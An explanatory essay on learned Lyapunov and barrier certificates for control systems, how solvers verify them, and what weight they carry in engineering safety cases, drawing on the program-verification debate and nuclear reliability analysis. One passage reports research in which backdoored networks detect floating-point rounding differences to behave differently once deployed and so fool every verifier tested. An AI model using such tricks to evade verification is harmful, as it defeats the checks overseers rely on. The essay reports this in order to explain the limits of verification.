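# Whether learned safety certificates can serve as evidence in safety cases

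## What safety certificates and safety cases are

A safety certificate is a mathematical function used to prove, without simulating every possible run, that a machine obeying known equations will stay out of danger or settle where its designers want it. The idea is more than a century old, but since the late 2010s researchers have increasingly trained neural networks to serve as certificates, often for machines whose controllers are also neural networks. A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a whole system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft all have them. A learned certificate is attractive evidence for a safety case because a verifier may be able to turn it into a proof. The value of that proof to the safety case depends on exactly what it proves.

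### The system and its controller

The state of a system, x, is a list of numbers that describes its present condition in enough detail to determine, together with any input, how it will change. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. The dynamics are the equations for how the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the control input, such as a motor torque. A controller is a rule that sets the input based on the state, u = π(x). Substituting this rule into the dynamics gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input, so each starting state has one future path, called its trajectory.

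Designers usually want a closed-loop system to be both stable and safe. Stability means that the system stays near a target and, in the stronger form used here, also settles there. Safety means that it never enters a forbidden set of states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction to computer science, where a safety property requires that bad things do not happen and a liveness property requires that good things eventually do. For example, a drone that hovers beside a wall forever satisfies safety but not liveness, because it never reaches its destination.

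Both properties concern infinitely many trajectories, and for most nonlinear systems nobody can write them down. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes certificates as scalar functions (functions that return a single number) whose existence implies the desired property. An engineer can therefore check inequalities at states instead of computing trajectories.

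### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

The idea comes from energy. Friction drains a swinging pendulum of energy until it hangs still, and one can see this without solving its equations of motion. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that any energy-like function will do, whether or not it has a physical meaning. With the target at x = 0, a function V is a Lyapunov function on a region if

- V(0) = 0,
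- V(x) > 0 at every other state of the region, and
- dV/dt < 0 at every other state of the region.

The rate dV/dt is the slope of V multiplied by the dynamics, ∇V(x) · f(x), so it depends only on the current state.

These conditions imply stability. A trajectory that starts where V equals c stays among the states where V is at most c, because V can only fall. V cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed, bounded set of states that excludes the target, where dV/dt is below some fixed negative number. V would then fall at least that fast and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the trajectory converges to the target. If dV/dt is merely never positive, the trajectory stays near the target but may not converge to it, and proving convergence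 requires a further argument.

This relies on the unstated assumption that the trajectory never leaves the region where the inequalities hold. Suppose an engineer has proved them on a square, and the level curves of V are long, thin ellipses that extend past two opposite sides. A trajectory can leave the square through one of those sides while V is still decreasing. Outside the square, the proof no longer applies and V may increase.

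The remedy is a forward invariant set, which no trajectory leaves once inside, and a Lyapunov function V can provide one. If the states with V ≤ c form a bounded set that lies wholly within the region, V is falling everywhere on the set's edge, so no trajectory can leave. Every trajectory that starts inside settles at the target. The set therefore lies within the region of attraction, which consists of all starting states from which the system settles at the target, though it may be much smaller than that region.

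### An example in one dimension

Take the system dx/dt = −x + x³, which Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses to teach the subject at MIT. The state is a single number and the target is 0. Try V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

This is negative only when |x| lies strictly between 0 and 1. A few values show how the system behaves.

| x | dx/dt | dV/dt | What the state does |
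|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 | moves towards 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.171 | −0.308 | moves towards 0, slowly |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | stays at 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.231 | 0.508 | moves away from 0 |

The set |x| ≤ 0.9 is the same as V ≤ 0.81. All three conditions hold on it, so it is forward invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. The proof also gives a convergence rate, because 1 − x² is at least 0.19 within this set and V therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 0.38 V. Any other positive bound on |x| below 1 would also work, and the true region of attraction is every x strictly between −1 and 1. Beyond 1 the cubic term dominates, and a state that starts at 1.1 goes to infinity in about 0.88 units of time.

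The example also shows why the conditions must hold at every state, not just at many. Suppose someone proposes the slightly larger set |x| ≤ 1.04 and tests it at 20 evenly spaced points, ±0.05, ±0.15, ..., ±0.95. V falls at all 20, yet a system that starts at 1.02 diverges. A trajectory passes through a continuum of states, and one untested region where V rises can be enough to carry it out of the set. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) screens candidate certificates on sampled states because this rejects bad ones quickly, but notes that passing the screen "provides no guarantee".

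### Barrier functions

Where the aim is only to keep out of trouble, a Lyapunov function asks for too much. It makes every one of its nested sublevel sets invariant, when one would do. A barrier function B drops the requirement to settle. Its sign separates the states the system may visit from those it must not:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and
- dB/dt > 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

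Some papers reverse the sign, but the logic is the same. B changes continuously along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts with B ≥ 0 must pass through B = 0 before it can reach an unsafe state. At the last moment when B was zero before turning negative, it would have to be level or falling, and the condition on dB/dt rules this out. The set where B ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant, and it contains no unsafe states.

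The result goes back to a paper that Mitio Nagumo published in German in 1942, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In the form that Ames and colleagues state, Nagumo's theorem requires only dB/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary, and this condition is both necessary and sufficient provided that the slope of B does not vanish there. For example, if B = x³ and dx/dt = −1, the slope of B is zero at x = 0, so dB/dt is zero and the inequality holds, but the state still crosses the boundary. The strict inequality in the list above excludes such cases.

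*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that every Lyapunov function yields barrier functions. In the one-dimensional example, B = 0.81 − x² is positive when |x| < 0.9, and it rises at 0.308 per unit of time when |x| = 0.9. If harm begins at |x| = 1, this B certifies that the system stays safe from any start with |x| < 0.9.

Cao and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with a controller. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). Their barrier function, B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², is zero on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, which is about 0.8 from the disc at the closest point. They had to show that the three barrier conditions hold and that the controller never produces an input outside the permitted range. They proved that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle.

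A control barrier function is a variant for systems whose controller has not been fixed. It requires that at every state some permitted input keeps B from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. Ames and colleagues use it as a filter, in which an optimiser changes an ordinary controller's proposed input as little as is needed to satisfy the condition. A control barrier function shows that a safe input exists, whereas a barrier function for the closed loop shows that a particular controller stays safe.

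### Why engineers learn certificates

None of this theory provides a method for finding V or B. Later theorems established that large classes of stable systems must have a Lyapunov function, but Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, note that these theorems don't show how to find one, and that the general problem is still open some 130 years after Lyapunov. Linear systems are easy, since solving a matrix equation produces a quadratic V. For mechanical systems, energy is a natural first guess. For other systems, designing a function by hand typically means choosing a form, such as a polynomial, and then tuning its coefficients, which Dawson and colleagues say takes a good deal of intuition and luck.

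Sum-of-squares methods automate the search by looking for a polynomial V such that V and −dV/dt are both sums of squared polynomials, so neither is ever negative. If the dynamics are also polynomial, then for a chosen degree this is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

Tedrake has found the approach surprisingly effective in practice, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables and the degree, and a neural network controller usually makes the closed loop non-polynomial. The approach can also fail when the dynamics are polynomial. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, present the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which settles at the origin from every starting point but has no global polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Proving its stability takes a function with a logarithm in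 it. They also show that deciding stability for cubic systems is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on all of them.

Neural networks provide a much wider range of candidate functions. The usual method is to sample many states, measure how badly the network violates the certificate conditions at each, and adjust its weights to reduce the average violation. Dawson and colleagues train a certificate for an inverted pendulum on 10,000 sampled states and one for a spacecraft holding its position near another on 100,000. A controller can be trained together with its certificate. By their account, Chang, Roohi and Gao were the first to propose this for Lyapunov functions, in 2019, using a solver that searched for violations and fed them back into training.

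Low violation at the sampled points is only a test result. A proof requires a separate check over the whole region, which may not be known in advance. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software demonstration, trains a neural Lyapunov function for dx/dt = −x + x³ on the interval from −2 to 2. Half of that interval lies outside the region of attraction, so no function can meet the conditions throughout it, and the software has to find where they can hold.

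In a newer approach, language models propose certificates as explicit formulas. Alfarano and colleagues trained a transformer that found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of randomly generated polynomial systems, compared with 2.1% for the best existing methods. Cao and colleagues combined a language model with automatic solvers and the proof assistant Lean, and obtained verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark systems. They still describe finding and verifying certificates for nonlinear, high-dimensional systems as an open challenge.

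### Safety cases

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a clearly structured argument, supported by evidence. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice grew out of disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

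Hawkins illustrates the parts with an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context defines the terms of that claim. The design document describes the pump, the user's guide describes routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument divides the top claim by hazard into smaller claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Evidence, such as analyses and test results, supports the lowest-level claims.

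A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) covers automated vehicles, for which nobody can list every situation in advance. It calls for the argument to explain how the evidence shows an absence of unreasonable risk and how far its assumptions will hold on the road. Even a documented safety case can be inadequate. The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson add that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them.

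Hawkins notes that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim probable but does not prove it. A verified certificate is deductive, which makes it appealing but also hard to place in a safety case. Its conclusion follows from its conditions by a proof, which Cao and colleagues have checked in Lean for each kind of certificate they use. But a safety case also needs reasons to believe that the conditions hold everywhere in the region and that the equations describe the machine. Hawkins separates risk arguments, which explain how a design controls a hazard, from confidence arguments, which explain why anyone should trust the risk argument and its evidence. A certificate can serve as evidence in a risk argument, but trusting the software that checked it requires a separate confidence argument.

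In the one-dimensional system, let x be the deviation of a machine from its set point, with harm beginning at |x| = 1. The certificate V = x² supports the claim that every solution of dx/dt = −x + x³ that starts within 0.9 stays within 0.9. An assessor wants to know that the machine will not reach 1 in service. That further claim depends on where the machine really starts, whether harm begins at 1, and whether the equation describes the machine accurately. Tedrake considers the same system with an uncertain coefficient on the cubic term, anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5. At 1.5, a state that starts at 0.9 grows without limit, even though the proof for the original equation is still correct. The question for any learned certificate is therefore which claim in a safety case it can support and what other evidence is needed alongside it.

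## Four views on what a certificate is worth as evidence

People who build, verify and assess safety-critical systems disagree about how much a verified certificate adds to a safety case. Toolmakers value it as a proof that covers infinitely many states. Critics answer that the proof is about a mathematical model, and that nothing can be proved about the physical machine. Some safety engineers would give a certificate a limited role alongside an independent safeguard. A fourth view is that statistics from samples are enough, and are all that can be obtained for large systems. Much of this dispute is older than learned certificates. Computer scientists argued over the same issues in the late 1980s, when they debated whether anyone could prove a computer program correct.

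### A proof covers every state

A test campaign can visit only finitely many of the infinitely many states in a region of a state space. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, describe a barrier certificate as "a formal proof of safety for the dynamical model". Their tool writes a single formula that is true of any state violating one of the three barrier conditions. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over real numbers can be satisfied, then searches for a state that makes the formula true. If the solver proves that there is none, the barrier conditions hold everywhere in the region, including at untested states.

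This arrangement also answers the common worry that machine learning offers no guarantee. The component that trains the network works from samples, and Peruffo and colleagues call it unsound, but only the solver has to be right. If a candidate is badly trained, the solver returns a violating state and training resumes, which takes more time but does not let the candidate be accepted as a proof. An assessor therefore does not need to know how the network was trained or why it works. By the same standard, Peruffo and colleagues class the usual sum-of-squares programs, an older method, as unsound because they rely on numerical optimisation that nobody checks afterwards. The drawback of the loop is that it may run forever, and a system for which it finds no certificate may still be safe.

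Dawson and colleagues argue that learned controllers are easier to trust when a certificate is trained alongside them. The certificate supplies evidence that the controller is safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces only the controller, so its safety has to be established separately.

This attitude goes back to the first decades of computing. McCarthy (1985), in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, compared debugging a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, explains why software tests extrapolate so badly. An experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how a car will cope with a steep hill or a dirt road, but a computer system is more like a car that drives beautifully and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves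 blew underneath it.

The comparison fits certificates less well than it fits programs. A neural certificate is normally a continuous function, so its value at one state constrains its values nearby. How tightly depends on how steep the function and the dynamics are, and someone has to establish that steepness before a sample can be evidence about any state other than the one sampled.

Paulson also cites a search for bugs in C compilers. The bugs that researchers found in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, were in its unverified parts, and he concludes that bugs do not turn up in verified code. But the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, timing and performance, and the kernel's behaviour with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface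 is the one they intended. Similarly, someone still has to check that the unsafe set in a certificate's formula contains all the states that would cause harm.

### The proof is about a model

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance, which he took its advocates to promise, is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects. People learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a deduction.

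His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Barwise repeated the quotation in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, for an audience of mathematicians. One of them, Richard Dudley of MIT, wrote in to say that Hoare's sentence had included the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that this did not settle the dispute, because "environment" can mean either the program's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

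In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten verification researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that nobody in the field offered an absolute guarantee and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of proof. One signatory, Nancy Leveson, later criticised safety cases too. Fetzer answered that he had never called verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He was criticising people who pursued relative verification while believing they had absolute verification.

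The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary, but McCarthy, for one, came close to claiming that. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft reply to the controversy, gave the field's goal as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". The same draft lists five ways a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may break down, its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler may contain an error, the proof checker may be faulty, or the specification may not match what the customer wanted.

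In another reply, which Barwise recounts, Bevier, Smith and Young tried to narrow the gap between model and machine. They argued that a model can describe a machine down to its individual logic gates, where physical and mathematical behaviour differ very little, and that anyone who rejects even this link must also reject physical science. Dobson and Randell thought that advocates had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program is correct for an explanation of why it is correct.

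In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that nobody can prove anything about a program that runs on hardware. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, the proof takes a single step. The refutation works, but a specification that rules nothing out is no use to an assessor.

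Barwise's own diagnosis has lasted better. He thought both sides were prone to a "Fallacy of Identification", confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Verification is applied mathematics, so its theorems are true of the model and describe the world to the extent that the model fits it, which usually has to be established by evidence rather than proof. Barwise was optimistic about modelling computers, since people design them and know how they work, but much less optimistic about modelling their surroundings. Many failures come from situations and uses that nobody anticipated, and he wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those.

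McCarthy made a similar distinction using the example of a program that controls aircraft landings. One kind of specification concerns only inputs and outputs, such as a rule that the program clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program obeys that rule depends only on its text. Another kind concerns effects in the world, such as aircraft landing safely. That depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. Whether the program meets this second kind of specification is a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft.

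Learned certificates are harder to defend than proofs about programs. A proof about a program can be limited to inputs and outputs, but a certificate's barrier conditions can't be written down without the dynamics, which are a theory of a physical machine. Defenders of program verification could point to how well engineers understand logic gates, and a certificate for a drone needs comparable evidence about air, motors and batteries.

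A narrower modern version of Fetzer's objection concerns the computation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that neural network verifiers examine the wrong object, because they prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour when run in a particular environment. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still compute a different function.

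These networks were classifiers with deliberate backdoors. The result shows that a correct proof about the ideal network can be worthless as evidence about the deployed one if an assessor cannot rule out tampering, but not that ordinary rounding would invalidate a certificate trained without tampering. Unlike Fetzer, Szász and colleagues do not regard the gap between the ideal and deployed networks as permanent. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as one way to verify the deployed network.

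### The proof counts beside an independent safeguard

Some engineers use runtime assurance to avoid having to prove a complex controller safe. A simple component that they can verify sits between the controller and the machine, and overrides the controller when necessary. In the switching form, known as simplex, a monitor hands control to a simple backup controller when the system nears danger. In the filtering form, the component corrects individual commands, as Ames and colleagues do with a control barrier function.

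Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a wall, and the drone can always brake at 4 metres per second squared. At 4 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop. A filter can replace any command that would leave too little room to brake and let the rest through. The assessor can then concentrate on the short braking calculation and the software that performs it, and largely ignore how the network makes decisions.

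Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how such a filter could help a neural network controller meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two handbook sections they analysed, they singled out two criteria for which complete verification of a complex network was impractical. One requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events, and the other requires a plan to verify all of the system's functions. They argue that every command passes through the filter, which outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. Their argument covers only the hazards that those constraints describe.

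In this scheme, a verified certificate supports one claim among many. The mathematics of the barrier functions is one item in a long list of required evidence, which also includes review of the vehicle model, higher-fidelity simulation, a table of disturbance limits, documentation of the control system's states, rates and delays, and analysis of extreme cases.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to quantify the reliability of this kind of arrangement. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of its reactor's two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one in a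 thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might be possible to claim that its design has no faults.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such channels is a mistake if the channels are ordinary. A failure of one is a sign that the demand was difficult, and so makes a failure of the other more likely. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult ones and on none of the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on difficult demands are otherwise unrelated, both fail on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the one in a million that multiplying gives.

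Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel, B, is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. There are four possible cases on any demand, depending on whether A fails and whether B is perfect.

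| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | system safe | system safe |
| A fails | system safe | assume the system fails |

The bottom right-hand cell uses the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B always fails, even though it might work on most demands. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

These two events are independent once p_A and p_B are known. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about the channel as a whole. It does not vary from one demand to the next, so it carries no information about whether this particular demand will defeat A. Therefore

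P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The result holds only if each channel can make the system safe by itself, the two share very little machinery, the safety properties that define a failure are the right ones, and p_A reflects the demands that occur in service. Assessors also have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B as well.

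To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels together. They suggest 10⁻⁵, a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause failures. The total in the example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the simple product. C also limits how far better proofs can lower the total. Reducing the chance that B is imperfect from 1% to 0.01% would cut the product a hundredfold, but the total only by about half, to just over 10⁻⁵.

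Littlewood and Rushby do not equate a proof with perfection, because a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A mechanically checked proof is strong evidence that p_B is small, but it does not make p_B zero. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the demand for perfection in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, which analyses a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

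Verifying a learned certificate's barrier conditions can therefore lower p_B if the barrier function is part of a simple safeguard. Errors in the equations used in the proof may instead belong in C. If engineers trained the main controller in a simulator that uses the same equations, one mistake could disable both the controller and the safeguard.

An aircraft in flight, unlike a reactor, cannot be shut down safely. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby analyse a design in which a simple monitor checks an operational channel, and the monitor's false alarms are themselves a hazard. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring software classified a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and reset part of the electronics, as its specification required. The aircraft was in a series of stalls and really was rolling that fast, and the reset left the pilots without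 their main instruments at a critical point in the recovery.

An overly cautious barrier function could cause the same kind of trouble, and its proof would still be valid. The barrier conditions do not limit how often a filter intervenes unnecessarily or what else an intervention might disrupt.

### Statistics from samples are enough

The main argument for relying on samples is that exact verification is difficult. Rowanhill and colleagues call direct verification of complex neural network controllers immature, and note that the computation it requires can grow exponentially in the worst case. Meanwhile, engineers apply learned certificates to very large systems. Dawson and colleagues list the control of more than 1,000 agents among the field's successes, and describe the networks in this line of work as learning "approximate" certificate functions. If exact verification cannot scale to such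 systems, statistical evidence may be the only kind available in practice.

Statistical evidence also has an advantage over proofs, because a test of the deployed machine includes its friction, sensor noise, rounding errors and software faults even if no one has written equations for them. Szász and colleagues similarly concede that a search for inputs that make a network misbehave does address the deployed network, provided the search runs on the deployed implementation. Such a search can still miss a fault, but not merely because the model omits it.

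There is also a precedent in Sizewell B, where the requirement on the primary system was a failure rate, not a proof of correctness. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support strong claims down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand. A system that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests, so passing them all is good evidence of a lower rate.

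They attach two conditions. The tests must occur with the same probabilities as demands in real operation, and the method for deciding whether the system responded correctly must be reliable. The first condition is hard to meet for learned controllers, because a robot in a new building or a car in a new city meets a different mix of situations. Retraining the network also produces a different system, to which the earlier successes may no longer apply.

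Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each condition must occur less than once in a billion hours for the expected number of such failures across the fleet to be below one. Demonstrating that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure.

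The value of statistical evidence for a certificate also depends on what the samples measure. A tester can count the fraction of states that violate a certificate condition, or the fraction of complete runs that end in harm. These fractions may differ widely, because a tiny region of violations on the boundary of the safe set could lie where no trajectory goes or where most trajectories pass. The case for statistical evidence is therefore stronger when the samples are complete runs of the real system than when they are points at which the tester has evaluated a network.

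### Where the views part

People disagree less about what a successful check proves than it appears from the heated 1989 letters. Barwise observed that both camps thought certainty was possible about the mathematical model but not about the physical computer. They differed over how much the gap between the two matters. For a certificate, the model includes the dynamics, the controller, the range of disturbances and the arithmetic, and disputes about a certificate's value are often about one of these.

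Whether verification can scale is a factual question, and better algorithms could change the answer. If verifiers could handle the systems that companies deploy, it would be wrong to argue that statistics are the only option, but it would still be valid to argue that tests exercise the real machine.

People disagree more deeply about whether to trust the tools. Critics of program verification argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it and use it, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Barwise hoped that automated checkers could take over some of that work. McCarthy thought the checker's own correctness was a manageable problem, because the checker is a single program that merits extensive human effort. Littlewood and Rushby would include any remaining doubt about the tools in the probability that the safeguard is imperfect.

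A certificate proves nothing outside the region that a verifier has covered, and sample statistics are just as limited outside the conditions that produced them. Advocates of runtime assurance propose detecting when a system leaves these limits and switching to a simpler fallback, but a safe fallback does not always exist. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, notes that even an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

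Fetzer's objection remains strongest on whether the model fits the machine, since only measurements can establish that. A proof does at least make the assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to measure. But the measurements are limited too. According to the 2026 survey, the value of simulation depends on its fidelity, and physical trials cover only so many scenarios and hours.

Convention partly determines what assessors will accept. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, whatever the evidence, because some doubt about requirements and shared causes of failure always remains. Under such a limit, a certificate helps most when the safety case has not yet reached the limit, since a stronger proof earns no further credit after that.

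## How certificates are learned and checked with SMT and MILP solvers

An assessor who gives credit for a proof needs to know what produced it. Many learned certificates that carry a proof come from a learner–verifier loop, also called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which one program trains a candidate certificate and another searches for a state where the candidate fails. The verifier is often an SMT solver or a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. The choice of solver limits which networks and dynamics the loop can handle and affects what the proof covers.

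### One round of the loop

Suppose the one-dimensional system from earlier, dx/dt = −x + x³, starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and must never reach |x| ≥ 1.2. A real candidate would be a network with dozens of weights or more, but we use B(x) = c − x², with a single trainable number c, to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

The learner samples states and computes a loss, which is zero for samples that satisfy the barrier conditions and grows with the size of any violation. A starting state adds max(0, −B(x)) to the loss, and an unsafe state adds max(0, B(x)). The remaining condition, that dB/dt > 0 wherever B = 0, is harder to sample because a random point almost never lands exactly where B is zero. The learner therefore usually applies the penalty max(0, −dB/dt) to samples in a thin belt around that set, such as where |B(x)| ≤ 0.1.

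Suppose the samples lie 0.1 apart, at ±0.05, ±0.15 and so on, and training arrives at c = 1.21. B is then positive at every starting sample and negative at every unsafe one. The belt covers values of |x| from about 1.054 to 1.145 and contains no samples, so the loss is zero even though the candidate is wrong. Peruffo and colleagues found that training drifts towards candidates like this, since emptying the belt of samples quickly reduces the loss. They changed the loss to reward samples that lie in the belt and satisfy the condition.

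The verifier then receives the negation of the conditions. It searches the whole region, not just the samples, for a state x at which

- x is a starting state and B(x) < 0, or
- x is an unsafe state and B(x) ≥ 0, or
- B(x) = 0 and dB/dt ≤ 0.

With c = 1.21 the solver finds x = 1.1, where B is zero and dB/dt is −0.508. This counterexample goes into the training data, and training resumes. Any c that is at least 0.25 and less than 1 would satisfy all three conditions. Once the learner produces such a value, the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), meaning that no state makes the negated formula true.

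A single counterexample gives the learner little information, so Peruffo and colleagues add random points around it and follow the function's slope towards states where the violation is worse. They also check the conditions on starting and unsafe states first, because the derivative condition takes up most of the solver's time. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes Fossil 2.0, a tool that builds on this work. Fossil 2.0 rounds the candidate's coefficients before the check, since tiny ones, around 10⁻⁸, can slow a solver down. This does not weaken the proof, because the solver checks the rounded function, but the safety case should use that function rather than the network as trained.

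Some early systems had a verifier but did not feed its counterexamples back into training. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, trained a controller and a barrier function together for a model of a car following a straight path, using a grid of 65,536 states. Their first pair of networks reached zero loss but failed the check. They then required the derivative condition to hold with a margin of 0.01 at the samples, retrained, and obtained a pair that passed.

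### Why the loop may never stop

The formula the solver decides does not include the samples, so the loop is sound when it stops with a proof, but it is not guaranteed to stop.

No Lyapunov function exists for the same system on |x| ≤ 1.04. At x = 1 the system is at rest, so dV/dt is zero there for every V, and the condition dV/dt < 0 fails. The solver can therefore refute every candidate, and the loop will run forever. The loop can also fail to finish when a certificate does exist, because the chosen network is too small to represent it, training keeps missing it, or the solver spends too long on one query.

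Practitioners therefore limit how long the loop runs. Edwards and colleagues count a run as a failure if it has not found a certificate after 25 rounds, or 100 for certificates made of two functions. A success rate in this literature measures how often the loop found a provable certificate within such a limit.

### Exact and approximate SMT solving

Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, can decide questions about polynomials exactly. It draws on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the state space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Testing one point in a cell therefore shows whether the formula holds throughout that cell.

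For example, take V = x² on |x| ≤ 0.9. The derivative, −2x²(1 − x²), is zero at −1, 0 and 1, and the region ends at ±0.9. These five points and the six open intervals they create make eleven cells. The derivative's sign is constant within each cell, so one test per cell is enough to cover every state. The twenty evenly spaced tests of the same function earlier proved nothing because nobody had shown that the sign stays the same between them. With exact solving, "unsat" is a proof and a counterexample is a genuine violation.

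However, everything in the formula must be polynomial, including the network. Peruffo and colleagues use neurons that raise their weighted input to a power, and they alternate these with linear layers to keep the overall degree low. A network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons is a quadratic polynomial. Many of the "neural" certificates in this literature are therefore functions that an older method could also have represented, though the way of searching for them is new.

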